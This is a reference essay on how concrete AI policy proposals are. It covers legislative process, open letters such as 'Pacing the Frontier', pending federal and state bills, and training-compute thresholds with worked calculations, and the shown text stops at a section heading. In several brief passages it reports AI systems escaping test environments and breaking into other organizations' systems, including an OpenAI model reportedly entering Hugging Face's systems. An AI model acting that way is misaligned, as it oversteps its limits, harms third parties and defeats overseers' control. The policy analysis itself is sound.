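# How concrete the AI policy debate is, and which governance options have been worked out

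## What a concrete AI policy proposal contains

AI policy is the laws, agency rules and agreements through which governments influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Their subjects include faked images, biased hiring software and chatbots that befriend teenagers. Some AI policy work concerns severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Critics often complain that people who warn of such harm never say what governments should do about it. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of the technology, the available policy tools, and how a legislature turns an idea into a rule.

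### Frontier models and their risks

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that a company trains using very large amounts of data and computing power. It can then be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Laws usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

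Few companies build frontier models because doing so is expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives examples from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. The models it names date from March 2025 and are long outdated, though the list of companies is less so.

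Most proposals for governing these models address three dangers. The first is that somebody uses a model to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or to attack computer systems. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that AI lowers the barrier for groups without a state's resources and can search software for weaknesses automatically. The second is loss of control, where a model acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop. The third is theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.

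Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Writing rules is also difficult because the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders.

### The instruments

Eight instruments turn up repeatedly in the proposals.

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority has approved it.
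- A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Some laws oblige the developer to publish it.
- An audit is an outside body's examination of whether a developer has done what the law, or its own plan, requires.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to notify the government of dangerous events, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model.
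- An emergency order is a government order to suspend or restrict a model because of imminent danger.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm. Under strict liability it pays even if it was careful; under negligence the victim has to show carelessness.
- An international limit is an agreement among states to forbid the training of models beyond a set size or capability.

A compute threshold only determines who falls under the other rules. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the other instruments into those that prevent harm, such as licensing, and those that respond to it, such as incident reporting. Liability does some of both, because companies that may have to pay for harm take more care to avoid it. Prevention is more valuable when the harm can't be undone, as with most of the dangers above. But it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and if they are wrong, they burden harmless activity.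 Responding to harm lets a society learn from what actually happens, but only after people have been hurt.

### From an idea to an enforceable rule

Many US proposals begin as white papers, which set out a problem and a remedy without legal text. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a short framework of this kind on extreme risks from AI. They and Senator Maggie Hassan later turned it into a bill (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance at the Frontier*).

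Sponsors who want advice first may publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before it is formally introduced. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) describes a case from drug regulation. In the fall of 2012, drugs mixed at a compounding center in New England caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed thirty-two people. Staff from both parties on a Senate committee met with interested groups, wrote a draft and posted it online in April 2013 with a request for comments. Senators introduced the revised text as a bill the next month.

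An introduced bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. Committees do not formally consider every bill they receive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2018). Sitaraman cites a figure of about one bill in twenty becoming law. Introducing a bill therefore does not make it likely to become law, but it does put exact wording on the record. In a survey Sitaraman also cites, congressional staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and 25% to the White House and the agencies, so an advocacy group that can supply usable text has a real chance to shape a bill.

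A bill becomes a statute when both houses pass it and the president signs it. It also becomes one if the president takes no action for ten days while Congress is in session, or if two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto.

Even then, an inspector may have little to work with, because the laws Congress enacts are "rarely self-implementing", according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, and agencies supply the missing detail by making rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. A White House office reviews the rule if it is significant. The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A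 valid rule is as binding as a statute, but a court can strike down a rule if, for instance, the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

In the European Union, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt them. A regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is a law that directly binds companies in every member state. The Commission then adds detail through secondary legislation and guidelines, while technical standards and codes of practice give companies a recognized way to show that they comply.

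### Seven questions

A text can be vague or exact at any of these stages. Some white papers name the office, the deadline and the fine; some statutes leave all of them open. What matters for concreteness is whether a proposal answers seven questions:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What must they do?
3. Who checks?
4. What triggers intervention?
5. What is the penalty?
6. When does it start?
7. Who has the staff and money to run it?

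This list is the reference's own and has no official standing, but it overlaps with what professional drafters ask. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting*, revised in June 2026, tells a bill's sponsor to decide whom the policy applies to, who will carry it out, what happens if people do not follow it, when it takes effect and how it fits existing law. According to the guide, a bill that tells an agency to act already implies permission for Congress to fund the work, without limit, so it needs a funding clause only to cap the amount or the years. Congress must still vote the money separately, and it can use that vote to stop an agency from enforcing a rule.

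The guide has no separate question about triggers. One is worth adding for AI, because some proposals would let officials halt a model, and the effect of that power depends heavily on when they may use it.

In a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan and colleagues asked whether a plan would work. Their questions covered which risks are important and who should have primary oversight, who receives tasks and is able to perform them, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the proposal's aims. The seven questions set a lower bar because they test only whether anyone could carry out a proposal as written, so a proposal could answer all seven and still fail to make anyone safer.

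CSET applied its test to five US proposals from 2023 and 2024:

- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk
- a plan by three civil society groups called "Zero Trust AI Governance"
- a paper on frontier regulation by 24 scholars
- California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024
- the four senators' framework

The five proposals had the most in common on process. All of them relied on standards or frameworks for managing risk, and on sharing information between developers, users and government. They had little in common on techniques. Preventing model theft, marking AI-generated content, tracing harm back to an AI system and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power each appeared in two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Tracking risks before they turn into harm was the only technique that appeared in four.

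Some of that disagreement may only reflect silence, since a proposal that never mentioned a technique was counted as not sharing the assumption. But Narayanan and colleagues also judge that the methods other than content marking are not fully developed for AI. Four of the five proposals assume that government has enough technical talent, and four assume a working industry of outside auditors. Narayanan and colleagues doubt both assumptions, citing research that points to a shortage of technical workers and to auditors who lack independence.

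CSET picked these proposals partly because they recommend concrete actions, so the sample cannot show how common vague proposals are. But even these fairly concrete proposals leave some questions unanswered. The senators' framework specified no consequence for a developer who violated it, so it does not answer the fifth question. CSET also dropped the question of when to govern from its analysis, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which their measures should come.

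### A slogan turned into a rule

An inspector could not tell from the sentence "government should regulate dangerous AI" which companies to inspect. The figures that follow, except the compute threshold, are invented for illustration.

A concrete proposal first defines what it covers in terms an inspector can check, because "dangerous AI" could mean a chatbot, a drone or a hiring program. One option is to cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been repealed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering large developers as companies instead of covering particular models.

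The proposal then needs to replace "regulate" with an act that a company can perform or fail to perform. Suppose the developer must run a published test before release of whether people without training get further in planning a biological weapon with the model's help than without it. To check the results, an outside auditor repeats a sample of the test and reports to an office in the Commerce Department. If the group with the model outperforms the group without it by more than the margin the office allows, this triggers a ban on release until the developer fixes the fault and the model passes a retest. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million for each day the model is on the market in violation of these rules.

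The duties begin 180 days after enactment, with the office's own deadline for publishing the test set at 90. To run all this the bill creates forty technical posts and authorizes $30 million a year for five years. The core of the result might read:

> A developer may not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an approved auditor has certified that the model passed the test published under this section. The Office shall publish the test within 90 days.

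Small differences in wording can change what a proposal requires. In US drafting, "shall" requires an action and "may" only permits it, so an office that "may" publish a test never has to. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel also prefers the singular, because someone could argue that a plural rule such as "Drivers may not run red lights" doesn't apply to one driver at one light.

An inspector could check compliance with this rule using a training log, an auditor's certificate and a release date. The rule is also much narrower than the slogan it came from. It does not address stolen weights or loss of control, and its effectiveness depends on how good the test and the threshold are.

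### What precision costs

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, is about rules that fail in this way. "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", but it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The number is a proxy for what the lawmaker cares about, and technology can make it a less accurate one. The article gives several cases of this.

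In 1992 Congress wrote a detailed law on home copying of music, with royalties on digital recorders, because it expected digital audio tape to become a household standard. The law's definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, while recognizing that the ruling would make the law largely ineffective. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Its law defined driverless cars so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

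The closest parallel to a compute threshold is the US export control on supercomputers. In 1991 the legal definition of a supercomputer was any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government kept raising the figure as ordinary computers improved, including three times in 2000, when it reached 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the controls kept the same form until 2006.

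The article selected these cases to show how rules go wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. They are still a fair argument for leaving some flexibility. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behavior works. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as knowledge grows.

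Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that safety practices are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules at the start. The advice also makes the seventh question harder to answer. Unlike comparing a number with a threshold, deciding whether a company's precautions are adequate takes an expert, and CSET's study gives reason to doubt that governments have enough experts.

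Some writers would use fewer technical definitions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target uses and effects and rely sparingly on technical proxies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the more basic idea that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking.

Legislatures usually deal with the problem by delegating. Congress writes the duty and leaves the numbers to an agency, which has more technical expertise and can revise a rule without a new statute. The Congressional Research Service notes the long-standing objections that agency officials answer less directly to voters and may depart from what Congress meant. Until 2024, judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Before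 the ruling, LawAI had argued that the reasons for deference were especially strong for AI, since agencies know more than judges and move faster than Congress. According to *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action*, a statement by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Congress can still hand AI questions to an agency but has to do so expressly.

Drafters have other ways to keep a precise rule from becoming outdated, such as mandatory periodic reviews, but they disagree about purpose statements. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can consider that purpose when they interpret an outdated number. The House drafters discourage purpose statements that merely summarize a bill, because any mismatch with the operative text can lead to unforeseen interpretations. They accept, however,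 that a stated objective can help with a complex provision.

A proposal can delegate a decision and still be concrete. For example, a bill can order a named agency to set a threshold by a fixed date and state the purpose the threshold should serve. A bill that merely permits some agency to look into the matter is vague.

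## Open letters, statements of principle and the charge of vagueness

AI safety advocates are criticized by their own side, as well as by opponents, for calling for action without saying what it should be. AI governance researchers have long argued about why so few of their ideas reach lawmakers in a usable form. Some use the term "orphaned policies" for published and praised ideas that nobody has turned into legal text or taken to anyone who could adopt them.

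Antitrust law, for example, normally bars competitors from agreeing to change how they do business, and a pact among AI companies to slow down could look like such an agreement. In 2021 lawyers proposed that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies for meeting to discuss minimum safety standards. By 2025 nobody had drafted a letter making that promise for the Justice Department's head of antitrust to sign. Similarly, supporters of plans to make AI developers carry insurance never settled how much cover to require.

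Academic habits explain some of the vagueness. Researchers can compare five options without recommending any, but people drafting a bill have to choose one, which involves questions that many researchers find dull. When the Center for AI Policy drafted model legislation, congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run the proposed office. The group learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, is not a regulator and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. A related complaint is that governance groups long had few specific requests for Congress and few people to present them. One advocate estimated in 2025 that there were at least three researchers for every advocate.

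An informal scale that circulated among these advocates has four levels of concreteness. The first is a goal with no plan, such as never building an AI that people can't control. The second adds loose ideas for reaching the goal, such as safety tests or a ban. The third is a proposal with a mechanism but no settled numbers, such as licenses for models above some amount of training compute. The fourth includes the numbers and a draft of the form that companies would fill in. Most public letters are at the first or second level.

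### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The most famous open letter on AI is more specific than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published it in March 2023. The signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Their principle, as reproduced in the Longterm Wiki, was that labs should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They also proposed longer-term policies, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

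The letter specified a duration, an activity to stop and a fallback, but it had no workable definition of what it covered. "More powerful than GPT-4" might refer to training compute, test scores or something else, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a rival lab could not have known for certain whether its next model was covered. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it and attached no penalty. Some people in AI safety later regretted the episode for a different reason. Rapid progress in AI had brought them a burst of political attention that they had done little to earn, and the best proposal they had ready was a pause they considered deeply flawed.

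Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement answers none of the seven questions, and it is hard to see how it could have done so and kept those signatures, since the signatories agreed about the danger but disagreed about almost every remedy.

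In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The signatories would lift the ban only after "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the extinction statement, this proposes a rule and conditions for ending it. An official applying the rule would still have to decide which of today's training runs count as developing superintelligence, and which scientists to ask. Public support is easier to measure, and the organizers cited a poll in which 64% agreed with them and 5% favored the status quo, but they did not say how much support would end the ban. Campaigners for global red lines, also active that autumn, face the same problem of definition.

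### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight and called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026).

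The signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort" to build the technical means and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a request for help building the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

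The request at least has an addressee, but it only asks for "support" for an international effort, which a government could give through a treaty negotiation, a research grant or a speech. The statement gives companies no duties and names no office, budget or deadline. It also doesn't describe the circumstances in which anyone should use the tools once they exist.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the signatories had not said what form the interventions would take. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, went through the text clause by clause. The signatories had written that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Soares thought a reader could take those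 risks to be today's cases of AI systems escaping from test environments, while a signatory could mean machines displacing humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Soares was asking for candor about the danger, while Fist was pointing to missing content, and a statement can have one without the other. Soares's sentence is blunter than the original, but it would give an official nothing more to do, because it also specifies no office, duty or trigger.

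Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but still defended the published version. In Mowshowitz's view, the ambiguity was deliberate, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and specifying interventions in the letter would have been a serious mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported the softer text, and both companies endorsed it. By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed.

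### From the letter to a bill

Members of Congress responded within weeks. On August 4 Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). That phrase is as unspecific as the letter's wording. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wrote legal text instead, and introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act at the end of August. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to the letter.

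The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), as drafted for the House, would amend the law that governs NIST. Most of the work would fall to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Whitesides's office lists three provisions:

- CAISI would monitor how well AI systems can research and develop further AI models on their own.
- Federal evaluators could request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates.
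- Federal tests of a model before its release would have to measure its ability to do AI research autonomously.

An official could carry out these instructions, because they name an agency, a subject and the kind of figure to collect. But they would seem to cover only developers that have agreed to let the government test their models before release. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, developers would make the disclosures through the memorandums of understanding that set up this testing. MeriTalk, a trade publication, likewise describes the wider requests as applying to developers that take part in government testing.

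The bill's three provisions omit much of what the letter's signatories wanted, including an international effort and a means of slowing down. If CAISI's figures showed AI research suddenly accelerating, none of the provisions would require anyone to act. The sponsors reasonably answer that AI progress has to be measured before anyone can pace it. In *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), Harrigan argued that the country needs "a clear picture of what the most advanced systems can actually do". Whitesides's office added that no federal agency had advance visibility into a recent episode in which an AI system broke out of an internal test and compromised another organization's systems. Still, measurement was the easiest part of the letter's request to write into a bill, and probably the least likely to provoke opposition.

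The harder part is verification, because rival companies or countries would agree to slow down only if each could check on the others. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a white paper from the Institute for Progress, sets out steps toward making such checks possible. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to build verification technology. The consortium would coordinate hardware testbeds and the construction of a fully verifiable data center, and it would launch prize competitions with philanthropic money. Two federal research funders would start their own programs, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation. The paper has no legal force, but it identifies who would do most of these tasks.

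A California bill from December 2026 comes closer to a working limit on AI development. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which would file monthly safety reports for independent verification. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. These provisions are concrete, but "fastest-moving" needs a careful definition. Otherwise, the sixth-fastest lab could overtake the fifth and avoid the cap until the change was noticed.

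### Principles from a senator and from OpenAI

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Senate in mid-September that Americans needed "independent testing and real safeguards". On October 7 she published six principles. Some of the headings are vague, such as "Public Private Partnerships to Benefit the Public Good", but *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) gives more concrete detail beneath them.

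NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Cantwell lists the harms those standards must address: AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated improvement; and agents escaping from secure tests. Open-source models would get specialized standards. Developers should not release a covered model until it passes an independent audit against the standards.

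The audit requirement amounts to a form of licensing, because an auditor must confirm that a system meets the standards before it is released. It therefore covers more of the seven questions than "Pacing the Frontier" does, although its author calls it a principle. Somebody would still have to decide which systems could cause catastrophic harm before any auditor has examined them. And because NIST does not regulate, stopping a release would require either another office or new regulatory powers for NIST.

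On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, and they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

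Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post did not say where the first limit would sit, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the position today, because a limit binds nobody if it has no starting value and is free to rise later. Downes gives too little credit to the suggested measure, though. Labs could agree on a perplexity score and publish it, as OpenAI has begun to do, whereas they could never publish "how smart" a model is. They would first have to agree on the test text, since the score depends on it.

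Altman and Brockman also left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Ilya Sutskever similarly wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that "we don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". The post did propose an international authority to do the checking, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The later call is less specific about who would do this.

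Amodei published an essay the same day that gave specific numbers. Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. From then on, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the company had kept these promises. However, the promises are self-imposed and bind only Anthropic.

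### Detailed bills that have not become law

Bills with detailed text have not done well in Congress so far, which suggests that vagueness is not the main obstacle to legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on developers of advanced AI. US state legislatures, by comparison, enacted roughly one in eight of the AI bills introduced there in 2025.

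Such counts depend on what qualifies as an "AI bill", which is a loose category. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a bill on fraudulent online advertisements and another on subpoenas for copyright owners, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk. In the same week as Saxena's count, the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers, which a broader definition might have included. The counts show that a good deal of legal text exists and is not advancing toward enactment, but they don't measure how precise each bill is.

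Roll Call reported other obstacles in mid-September. Neither party had settled on a plan. President Trump had called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and opposed restrictions on American AI companies. The Senate's Republican whip, John Barrasso, doubted that any measure would get a vote, because time was short and the Senate had other priorities. Several of the stalled proposals were specific. One from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, for instance, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Vague bills might have fared worse, so this doesn't prove that detail is useless. But by the autumn of 2026, members of Congress who wanted operative text to vote on had several proposals to choose from.

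### The case for broad language

Defenders of open letters say that critics judge them as the wrong kind of document. A letter is meant to gather support, and more people will sign it if it leaves out the points they disagree on. "Pacing the Frontier" drew signatories with very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed in the belief that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while an OpenAI colleague who signed as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Both could support developing a tool, but a text that specified when to use it would probably have lost one of them.

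Some lawmakers seem to want this kind of signal. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that policymakers know they can't judge what is important, so credible public statements help them justify acting. The reader also cited as an example a July 2026 warning about AI and jobs, which more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Another reader expected little from a letter aimed at Washington, recalling that the physicists who signed a letter opposing nuclear weapons had little influence on what followed.

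The record of these letters fits the more hopeful view slightly better. The 2023 letter asked for a specific pause, which the labs did not carry out, while "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) asked for something looser and prompted a bipartisan bill in about a month. But days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that news alone might have produced a bill.

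People who write detailed law also use broad language when they want to reach a wide audience. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Another defense is that statutes often start out broad and leave the details to agencies, so advocates may not need a finished design before they seek support. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, follows this pattern. The Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, and within 360 days Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI welcomes this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The senators leave the eventual rules open but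 specify who must propose them and by when. "Pacing the Frontier" has no such deadline, so the comparison with statutes is only a partial defense of it.

Early detail can also split allies, as it did with the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which many safety advocates want, but it would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that the preemption made it unpopular with some of those advocates and with certain Democrats. Leaving preemption out of an open letter only postpones the dispute until someone drafts a bill. The delay may be worthwhile if the coalition is stronger by then, but not if a crisis comes first and lawmakers use whatever text is available, which is roughly what some advocates think happened in 2023.

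### "Light-touch" and "self-regulation"

Opponents of new rules also use slogans. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that AI companies needed no instruction from government: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that they should slow down if they wanted to. "Pacing the Frontier" had already described the difficulty, which is that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement to slow down together runs into antitrust law, as Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI signatories, pointed out. Self-regulation of this kind might therefore require government action, beginning with the waiver letter that nobody had drafted.

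Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", made a fuller proposal. Industry would work out how to regulate itself and what would give it "a consequence if people fall outside of those regulations", and Congress could write some of that into law. Tillis at least recognized that rules need penalties, but he would let the companies decide what the rules are.

"Light-touch" is the most common of these phrases. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a presidential veto creates an opening for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". A drafter would first need a list of the core concerns. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan and requiring it to pay outsiders to audit that plan might both count as light-touch,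 but they would cost the company very different amounts.

People who want no new law have less to specify, since their position requires no new inspector or budget. But they usually rely on existing law to deal with the worst cases. Trump wrote in September that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Lawyers could test that claim if the administration named the statutes it meant and the office that would enforce them against a company whose model had escaped.

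## Training-compute thresholds: deciding which models are covered

Most laws and bills on frontier AI use a training-compute threshold to determine whom they cover. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for risk because it was the best available test that an official could apply before anyone knew what a model could do.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before releasing it, and can estimate it before training starts because the chips have to be reserved in advance. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training compute also rises with cost. The nonprofit Epoch AI estimated a range for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the company's hints that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model, so a high threshold exempts most of them without any paperwork. Models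 trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, which is why lawmakers thought the measure was worth using.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it processes during training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

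A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to

> 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and well below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have used. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but California's law on frontier models would not cover it.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to

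> 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

This model is above both thresholds, so California's law and the EU's would both cover it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would also cover it if it passed.

Many very large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training on the same 20 trillion tokens would come to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

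A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. An inspector with the training logs could compare the two results. The legal thresholds are total operations, but people often confuse the total with the speed. Both Ball and Ramakrishnan and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describe the thresholds in operations per second.

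### The lines in use

| Text | Line (operations) | Effect of crossing it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The company becomes a "frontier developer" | In force |
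| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | The company becomes a "frontier developer" under federal law | Before Congress |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use 10²⁶, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison of state and federal texts.

The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds reflects a choice about which generation of models to cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sorts models into those below, at and above the frontier at the time. In 2024 the best models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the EU threshold covered them, while the US threshold would cover only their successors. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have been more cautious, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of unnecessary burdens at that level.

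Both thresholds are now lower relative to frontier models than when they were set. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, frontier training compute grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about seventeen months.

### How many models are over them

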